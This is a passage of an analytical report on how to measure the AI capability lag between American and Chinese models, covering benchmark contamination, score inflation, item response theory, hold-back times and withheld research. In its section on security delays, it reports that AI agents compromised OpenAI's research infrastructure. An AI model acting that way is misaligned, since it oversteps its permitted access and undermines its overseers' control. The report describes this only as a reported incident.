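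Meta, Google and Amazon had the most private variants in early 2025, so at that time the practice would have made American models look further ahead of Chinese ones than they were.

### Training on the test

Once someone publishes a benchmark, its questions and often its answers spread across the web. Developers train on web text, so a model may memorise the answers without anyone intending it, which is called contamination. A developer can also write thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Few people would call that cheating, and the model does learn something from it, but its score rises faster than its general ability.

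Singh and colleagues measured this by training versions of one model on the same amount of data while raising the share that came from Arena from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its results on other tasks hardly improved. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggest that developers can easily raise scores on public tests of programming and computer use in the same way. K3 scored above Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. This was partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it, and largely because they thought benchmarks were a poor proxy for real work.

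Contamination is the hardest of these problems to see in a developer's own table, because the score looks normal and anyone can reproduce it. It shows up only when the model does worse than expected on a new or unusual test of the same skill. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open-weight models do unexpectedly well on many benchmarks but are far behind on a few odd ones, such as ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests models on unfamiliar machine-learning problems.

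Replacing a contaminated test is also difficult. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, for example because the automatic checks rejected correct solutions.

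### How much developers overstate their scores

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compares developers' benchmark scores with independent ones. SPAR is a research fellowship programme on AI safety, and one of its fellows, Sam Donahue, wrote the study, which was last updated in March. Donahue collected results for 447 models and found 194 usable pairs in which a developer and an independent tester had run the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were higher by an average of 5.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55.

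American and Chinese developers did not differ significantly in how much they overstated their scores (p = 0.29). If both groups overstated equally, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 29 percent of the time. A moderate difference could still have gone undetected, because even if the pairs were split evenly between the two countries, the margin of error on the difference would be about three points either way. But the result does not support the common suspicion that Chinese companies are especially prone to exaggerate.

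The study is a project website, and the full paper it mentions does not seem to be publicly available. The site's pages disagree in places. On another page, Donahue gives p = 0.13 for the same comparison, which is also not significant. SPAR's *How We Built This* says a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across databases, and an audit of the method found 27 problems. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides to compare. The five-point figure is best taken as a rough average for those benchmarks, not as a correction to subtract from any particular score.

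It is still a useful yardstick for Moonshot's table, where eleven of K3's 19 wins over Sol were by less than five points. Overstated scores don't change the ranking if both companies overstate by the same amount, but they can when Moonshot compares its own run of K3 with an independent tester's run of a rival, as it did on ProgramBench, where K3 led Sol by 0.2.

Donahue also calculated the gap between the best American and Chinese models in February 2026, and got 6.8 percent from Artificial Analysis's index, 3 to 5 percent from Epoch AI's and 1.4 percent from the project's own index. Donahue attributes the small gap in the project's index to leaving out self-reported scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because Artificial Analysis also runs its tests independently and its index gives the widest gap. The choice and weighting of tests probably matter more.

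### Public and private benchmarks

Comparing public tests with private ones can reveal what SPAR's method misses. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong in May, used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot download. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. The study compares open and closed models rather than countries, but its results since July 2024 are almost the same when the only open models included are Chinese.

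The method works by timing when models reach certain scores:

1. Set a series of thresholds for each benchmark, usually every five percentage points.
2. For each threshold, find the date of the first closed model to reach it.
3. Find the date of the first open model to reach it, and count the months between the two.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass several thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 passed some of them on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months for each. The study assigns these gaps to January, when R1 closed them, because the length of a gap can't be known until it closes.

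An open model that passes several thresholds at once also closes the older gaps below its own level. Kimi K2.5 produced a data point of about ten months this way, although the model itself was less than ten months behind. The averages can therefore be somewhat longer than the lag in the usual sense. This affects both public and private benchmarks, so it does not obviously explain the difference between them.

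Other weaknesses affect the private figure more. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese model on another company's servers instead of the developer's own. Those servers sometimes run the model slightly badly, which lowers its score. Artificial Analysis began publishing an index of such losses in August 2026. Some private benchmarks are also only partly private. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, and the organisers of ARC-AGI have to send their questions to the companies whose closed models they test. Any leak of these questions would help closed models reach thresholds earlier and make the gap look longer.

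The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, an effect known as the winner's curse. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky run and also lengthens the measured gap. The public figure has a different weakness, which is that on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Ihle took the score of every open model counted as first across a threshold from public or self-reported sources.

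SPAR's study and Ihle's measure different things, so their results don't conflict. SPAR found no sign that Chinese developers exaggerate their scores more than others do, while Ihle found that it is mostly Chinese models that do worse on tests nobody can prepare for. If a model has memorised some of the answers to a public benchmark, its developer and an independent tester running the same questions could both get 90 percent, and SPAR's method would record no exaggeration. SPAR lists this among the study's limitations. SPAR's five points reflect how developers run and report tests, while Ihle's extra months may reflect how they train their models.

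Both results could then be right, because developers in the two countries may report their scores about equally generously while Chinese open models fit the public tests more closely. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4, which looked further behind on partly private tests, also support this explanation. But nobody has shown that training on the tests accounts for the whole difference of about four months. Private benchmarks also cover different skills, and all three benchmarks that Ihle classed as reasoning tests were private. If Chinese models are weaker at unfamiliar reasoning, they would do worse on those tests even without having trained on public benchmarks.

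## Testing a rival's released models and converting scores into months

An outside tester can avoid many of these problems by running a rival's model on tests that its developer did not choose. The most thorough public example is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, which estimated that V4 lagged by about eight months, whereas DeepSeek's own results had suggested two. Converting raw scores into months takes several steps, and other testers do some of them differently.

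### What CAISI tested

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, of which seven were public and two were held-out (private). CAISI wrote one of the held-out benchmarks, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles a few outside companies may have seen. CAISI fixed the set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop one because V4 had done well on it.

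| Field | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
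| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All fields | Estimated ability | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind in hacking and on the two held-out tests. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, yet its estimated ability is 199 points lower. The way CAISI calculated the bottom row explains why.

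### Item response theory

Exam designers use item response theory to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50 percent. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It gave the five fields equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together counted the same as ARC-AGI-2 alone. The method also works when some results are missing, because it accounts for the difficulty of the tasks a model did attempt. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking tasks and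 used the fitted values to estimate its score on the full set.

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

So GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any task. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 percent. On a harder task that V4 solves 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time. On an easy one that V4 solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99 percent. The same difference in ability appears as 51 percentage points on the hard task and nine on the easy one. This is why the mathematics tests, which all three models had nearly mastered, are a poor measure of the gap. Where V4 beat Opus 4.6, it did so by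 one to five points, but it lost by 14 to 17 points on the hacking test and the two held-out tests.

The statistical model's main weakness is its assumption that a single ability explains performance in every field. V4 is much closer to GPT-5.5 in olympiad mathematics than 460 points suggests, but not in hacking. The benchmark scores also don't directly show a 14-fold difference in odds. On ARC-AGI-2, 46 percent against 79 percent is only about 4.4 times the odds. A smaller difference is partly to be expected because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither can, but the single-ability model may also fit imperfectly.

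### From ability to months

CAISI measured its eight-month gap from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 because that model's ability was close to V4's. Its margin of error for V4's ability was 28 points either way. If GPT-5 stood at about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is about half a month of progress. But the margin covers only chance variation in the results, not the choice of tests or conversion method, which can change the estimate by several months.

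Epoch AI used a different rule to estimate its four-month average lag between open and closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error, it repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated every model's ability. An open model counted as having caught up if its ability was higher than the closed model's in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated ability to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months.

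The scores can also support a longer lag. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Epoch also compared the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That interval is close to the eight-month gap CAISI found between V4 and the American frontier. Much of the apparent disagreement between Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight therefore comes from how they converted scores into months, although they also used different tests.

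Uneven releases make the conversion harder. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. K2.6 was eight months behind if counted from GPT-5's release, but five if counted from Gemini 3 Pro's. Analysts can instead fit a line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This smooths out the timing of releases but can hide a real change of pace.

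scaling01 used both approaches on Kimi K3 in July 2026, on two indexes:

| Index | Lag from neighbouring models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |

The choice of index mattered more than the choice of method. Agentic work and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. The ECI figures are less certain because scaling01 had to calculate K3's score from early results, some of which Moonshot had published itself.

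All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. scaling01 also estimated the second figure by extending the Chinese trend line, and expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April 2026 announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14. A sudden American advance lengthens this forward-looking gap at once, but lengthens the backward-looking lag only as time passes without the follower catching up.

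### Why percentages are a poor measure

In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported the Stanford AI Index's 2.7 percent gap as near parity between the two countries. The figure came from the Arena ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) and Dola-Seed 2.0 (1,464). On Arena's scale, as on CAISI's, 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, so a 39-point difference means that users would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons. That is a small lead, but the percentage gap is not a meaningful measure of it, because the zero point on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4 percent, without changing the win rate in either case.

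A percentage gap between ordinary test scores has a fixed zero, but it shrinks as the models approach full marks. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), an article by ChinaTechNews.com, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. The fall came after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did well in a ranking of agentic coding. CAISI tested the same model and found it about six months behind. Neither figure can be calculated from the other, because a percentage gap doesn't show how fast the leader is improving.

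### What eight months is worth

A lag in months has the opposite problem, since it gives no idea of how much better the leader's models are. One way to convert it is to use the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend applies to both countries' models:

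2^(8/3.6) ≈ 4.7

If a country were eight months behind, its models could handle tasks about a fifth as long as the leader's models could. METR estimated that the best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours, so the follower's would manage tasks of about six hours. If the lag were four months, the leader's models would handle tasks 2.2 times as long as the follower's.

The difference in ability that a given lag implies depends heavily on the pace of progress. In March 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, an eight-month lag would have meant only a 2.2-fold difference. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability doubles. But it would be a mistake to apply the 4.7-fold figure to everything, because it comes from software tasks, whereas CAISI's eight months is an average over five fields. A model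 that can work on longer tasks is also not necessarily more useful by the same factor.

### Later tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put it level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months. In hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is about four months older than GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

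The scores give little support for the conclusion that China gained two months between V4 and GLM-5.2. On seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reported for both models, their scores were within about two points of each other, and GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than V4 on PortBench. The exception was the hacking test, where GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent and V4 an estimated 32. CAISI had also changed the suite. It added ExploitBench, another hacking test, and left out ARC-AGI-2, which had been the earlier evaluation's only benchmark in its field and on which V4 had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5. That change probably accounts for some of the two months.

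Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability before Moonshot released the weights. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of V8 (the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32 percent over 41 flaws, and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76 percent. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

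The joint test's results also depend heavily on what the testers count. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 got 60 percent as far as the best American models on average. But it finished the attack only once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times. TechInformed noted that K3's one success showed it could finish under test conditions, not how reliably it could attack real companies. The test network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert the results into months, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

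UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2 independently. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. CAISI had reached the same result with different tasks. On the simulated network, which requires a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. UK AISI treated this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks.

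More recent estimates are at the longer end of that range. In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. In September, it had found open models about seven months behind on a test that involved reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. The lag in hacking may have grown since the summer. American models made an unusually large advance in April, and UK AISI had warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match it. But Epoch used its own index, so the change of tester could also explain the longer estimate.

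### Objections to CAISI's evaluations

Nobody outside CAISI can check the scores on PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 looked weakest. In May CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of the test later, and its July assessment of GLM-5.2 included a short one. CAISI can't fully answer this objection, because keeping the test secret stops developers from training on it. Outsiders can still download V4 and rerun the seven public benchmarks, but these mostly show a smaller gap. American companies also had a chance to see the PortBench questions, because CAISI reached their models through online services but ran the Chinese models on its own servers. There is no evidence that they used that chance.

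CAISI is also not neutral. Its parent standards agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to secure and advance American leadership in AI, and a presidential plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. A Chinese reader could reasonably suspect it of favouring tests that suit American models. Fixing the suite in advance prevents CAISI from choosing tests after seeing the results, but it could still choose tests on which earlier Chinese models had done badly. One chart in the V4 evaluation shows the tests DeepSeek reported alongside only those CAISI tests on which V4 was behind, though the eight-month estimate does not depend on this chart.

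CAISI's published results are better evidence of its fairness. CAISI (2025) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests, by 93.1 percent to 91.8. UK AISI's matching result for GLM-5.2 also suggests that CAISI is fair, although Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together.

The cost comparison is easier to dispute. CAISI compared V4's costs with those of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, the only one left after it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. This comparison suits a buyer who wants the cheapest model of roughly V4's ability, but excluding expensive models makes V4's price advantage look modest. UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which had similar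 hacking ability, and put the cost per task at $0.28 for V4 and $12.50 for Opus, a 45-fold difference.

Finally, CAISI's tests may understate what the Chinese models can do. It ran every model in the same simple agent software with the same token limits, whereas developers often use software tuned to their own model. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers' for such reasons. It did use DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that it had installed V4 correctly. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test, so matching that score doesn't show whether the agent software suited V4 on long programming or hacking tasks.

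The test set-up can affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai had written for such tests, so it used the prompt. UK AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Equal token limits also don't account for price. V4's tokens were so much cheaper than Opus's that a user with a fixed budget could let V4 work far longer or try many more times. Neither institute measured how much of the gap this would close.

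## Judging what is held back: unreleased models and withheld research

An analyst in Washington can download GLM-5.2 and one in Beijing can pay to use GPT-5.5, but neither can test a model that its developer hasn't released. To infer the internal frontier from the public one, they have to estimate hold-back time, which is how long a developer has a working model before releasing it or one equally capable. No company publishes this figure regularly. American companies have disclosed enough dates for a rough estimate, but Chinese companies have disclosed almost none.

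### Dated cases

| Model | Developer had it by | Developer disclosed it | Equally capable model on general release | Time held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023, in an early form | September 2024 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 | July 2025 | OpenAI planned to wait many months | Unclear |
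| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, with safeguards | 15 weeks |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | August 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic planned none | Unclear |
| Unnamed model (OpenAI) | 22 November 2026 | 22 November 2026 | None by 30 November | At least 8 days |

The two oldest figures, for GPT-4 and o1, are probably too long. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, also give about seven months, but they count from the end of pretraining, so OpenAI spent part of that time finishing the model. They date o1 from November 2023 because Q*, the project behind it, existed by then, but outsiders don't know how good Q* was at that point.

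On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not release a model that good at mathematics for many months. GPT-5, which came out less than three weeks later, was a different model. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI. Outsiders learned of two unreleased models in one week, but only because a famous contest gave both companies a reason to show them. They learned little about what either model could do outside mathematics.

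Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented history. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic announced it six weeks after staff began using it widely, and gave access only to selected partners for securing software. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, so the public still could not use all of Mythos's hacking ability in June. For a military analyst, the 15-week gap in the table is therefore an underestimate.

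Anthropic's six weeks of secrecy about Mythos Preview hid much more than six weeks of ordinary progress. The forum post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the model scored about 161 on the company's internal capability index, against about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6, its best released model. Anthropic's models had previously taken about six months to gain eight points. The early version held back in those weeks may have scored lower than the final one, but an outsider who assumed in March that Anthropic's internal models were six weeks of normal progress ahead would still have badly underestimated their lead.

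Model 2 seems to be a much smaller step. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic described it in an August 2026 risk report as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, and said it would use the model only internally. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, which Mowshowitz converted into about a month of progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) read a slightly larger gap from a later graph but estimated three weeks, because Anthropic's models were by then gaining points faster. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's capabilities, since Anthropic built it for internal work and may not have trained it in many general skills.

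These cases are also a biased sample, because they include only models that a developer eventually chose to mention. A company that wanted to hide a model for a long time would not have put it in a risk report.

### Chinese hold-back

A similar table for China would be nearly empty. Z.ai had not released GLM-5.5 as of November 2026, but the model was late and still in training, so Z.ai was not holding back a finished model. Moonshot has not said how long it used Kimi K3 internally before opening it to users. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models of four companies, all American: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

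Outsiders can set a loose upper limit on how long a developer held back an open model by finding the latest events covered in its training data. If the data covers events in January and the model comes out in June, the developer can't have finished training it before January, so the hold-back was at most six months. But developers often train on data that is already months old, in which case the actual hold-back is much shorter than the limit.

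Where there is no direct evidence of how long developers hold models back, analysts have to reason from motives. Chinese companies have reason to release quickly because they have many domestic rivals and most have no lead to protect. Cloutier and colleagues consider the objection that Anthropic and OpenAI spend more time on safety testing than Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) do, which would make Chinese models appear to catch up sooner than they do. They reply that American companies' delays are not new. That answers the objection for trends in the gap, but a difference in testing time would still make a comparison of released models too favourable to China. It seems reasonable to assume that Chinese developers hold models back for less time than American ones, though nobody has the dates to confirm it.

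### Why companies wait and why they don't

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of what it could do to other people's software. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, did not require this. A rival could not have predicted the decision from that policy, so published safety rules are a weak guide to how long a company will hold a model back.

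Security problems can delay a model before it is finished. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company shut down part of its training system on 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened its rules on where staff could run its Astra model, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models, and the total hardly changed. Such a delay slows progress on a company's internal models as well as its public ones, so an analyst should not count all of it as hold-back.

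Chips are another constraint, because a company needs them both to serve customers and to do research. A large model may be worth running for a few hundred researchers before the company has enough chips to run it for millions of customers. In China, a chip shortage may instead shorten the time that models are held back, because it gives developers a reason to release their weights.

Companies also want to use their best models for research. Mink points out in its newsletter article *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern* that early access gives developers time to reorganise their research around a model. A company can use a model and sell it at the same time, so this alone isn't a reason to withhold it. It becomes one if releasing the model would help competitors' engineers equally or let competitors train on its answers.

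But competition and the need for revenue give companies reasons to release models sooner. Cloutier and colleagues found that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in 2022–24 to 120 in the next period and 51 since 2025. Frequent releases don't prove that companies hold models back only briefly, because a company could release a model every 51 days and still have held each one for seven months. But it would have little reason to sell an old model while a finished, better one earned nothing. Buck and Anders argue that OpenAI probably can't afford to hold back a leading model for seven months any more.

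They add that this could reverse, because a company whose AI was speeding up its research might get so far ahead that it could keep its customers without releasing its best model. Model 2 could be an early sign of this, or just a specialised tool that few customers would have wanted.

American companies in 2026 typically seem to hold models back for between a few weeks and four months. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues likewise describe internal use lasting weeks or months before a release in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The range is rough because Mythos Preview is the only 2026 case with both a start and an end date.

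### How far ahead insiders are

Buck and Anders instead asked how useful an insider's knowledge is. They imagined choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with its access to private information, and a crystal ball showing everything an outsider would know some number of months from now. Buck guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. Company staff Buck asked gave a similar median answer.

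This measures how useful the information would be for making AI safe, not how long it is held back. Buck and Anders think the most important part concerns how companies train models to behave well. They believe insiders no longer learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because companies now release models fairly quickly. The outsider in the comparison is also unusually well informed, since Buck regularly talks to researchers at these companies. An analyst in Beijing with no such contacts would be further behind. But an employee mostly knows the secrets of one company and has to rely on rumours about the others.

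### What companies disclose about internal progress

In autumn 2026, all three leading American developers published information about AI's effect on their own research. Analysts in China got much of this information without having to gather it themselves.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its researchers' AI agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, gave that figure as $2,400. Agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at writing the code that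 runs models for users.

A rival can infer from this that OpenAI has a large amount of computing power to spend on its own research and has reorganised much of its daily work around agents, but not how much faster its models are improving. OpenAI warned that the overall pace probably won't match these numbers, because the tasks that AI does worst become the bottleneck. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that benchmark trends imply AI can reliably handle tasks about 33 times as long as those it manages inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. We should expect a large difference because the comparison is between tidy test problems and messy real ones, but the gap is still a good reason not to assume that a model's benchmark scores translate directly into faster research.

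Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. If so, a rival might be able to estimate Google's progress from its spending on chips. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Outsiders can't tell whether Google's practices changed in those few weeks or the two statements use different standards for what counts as major.

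Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organization, work at the company for eleven weeks. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, scores on Anthropic's index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but at only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

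Commentators disagree about how much of this outsiders could have seen without METR. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, and that only the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, counters that Anthropic's acceleration is visible in Epoch AI's public index, and compares it to OpenAI's in 2024. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's margin of error, so in this case the public models reflected the pace of progress fairly well, although they were a poor guide to Anthropic's best model in March.

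The wording of a public disclosure may also be more cautious than the company's private view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. After reading that version, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic later said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

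### An unreleased model on a graph

In an unusual disclosure on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of 13 of the company's models, including one it had not released. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model, after pretraining alone, predicts the next token of unseen text, so lower is better. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), reported a value of 0.732 for the unreleased model. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens (e^0.732 ≈ 2.1).

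Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This gives outsiders a way to convert a gap into time:

months ahead ≈ 12 × (best released model's score − unreleased model's score) / 0.156

An unreleased model that scored 0.026 lower than the best released one would be about two months ahead on this trend.

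The conversion may not be a good guide to ability, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, which log-perplexity does not measure. A rival relying on it would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress. The scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens and on the test text, which came from OpenAI's own code, so a Chinese company can't run its own models on that text to compare. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but said the need for shared safety standards outweighed this.

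### Withheld research

Companies hold back research as well as models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more people to approve papers before publication. A researcher there could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. The transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. When DeepMind publishes a strategic paper about generative AI, an analyst should assume the company has known the result for at least half a year.

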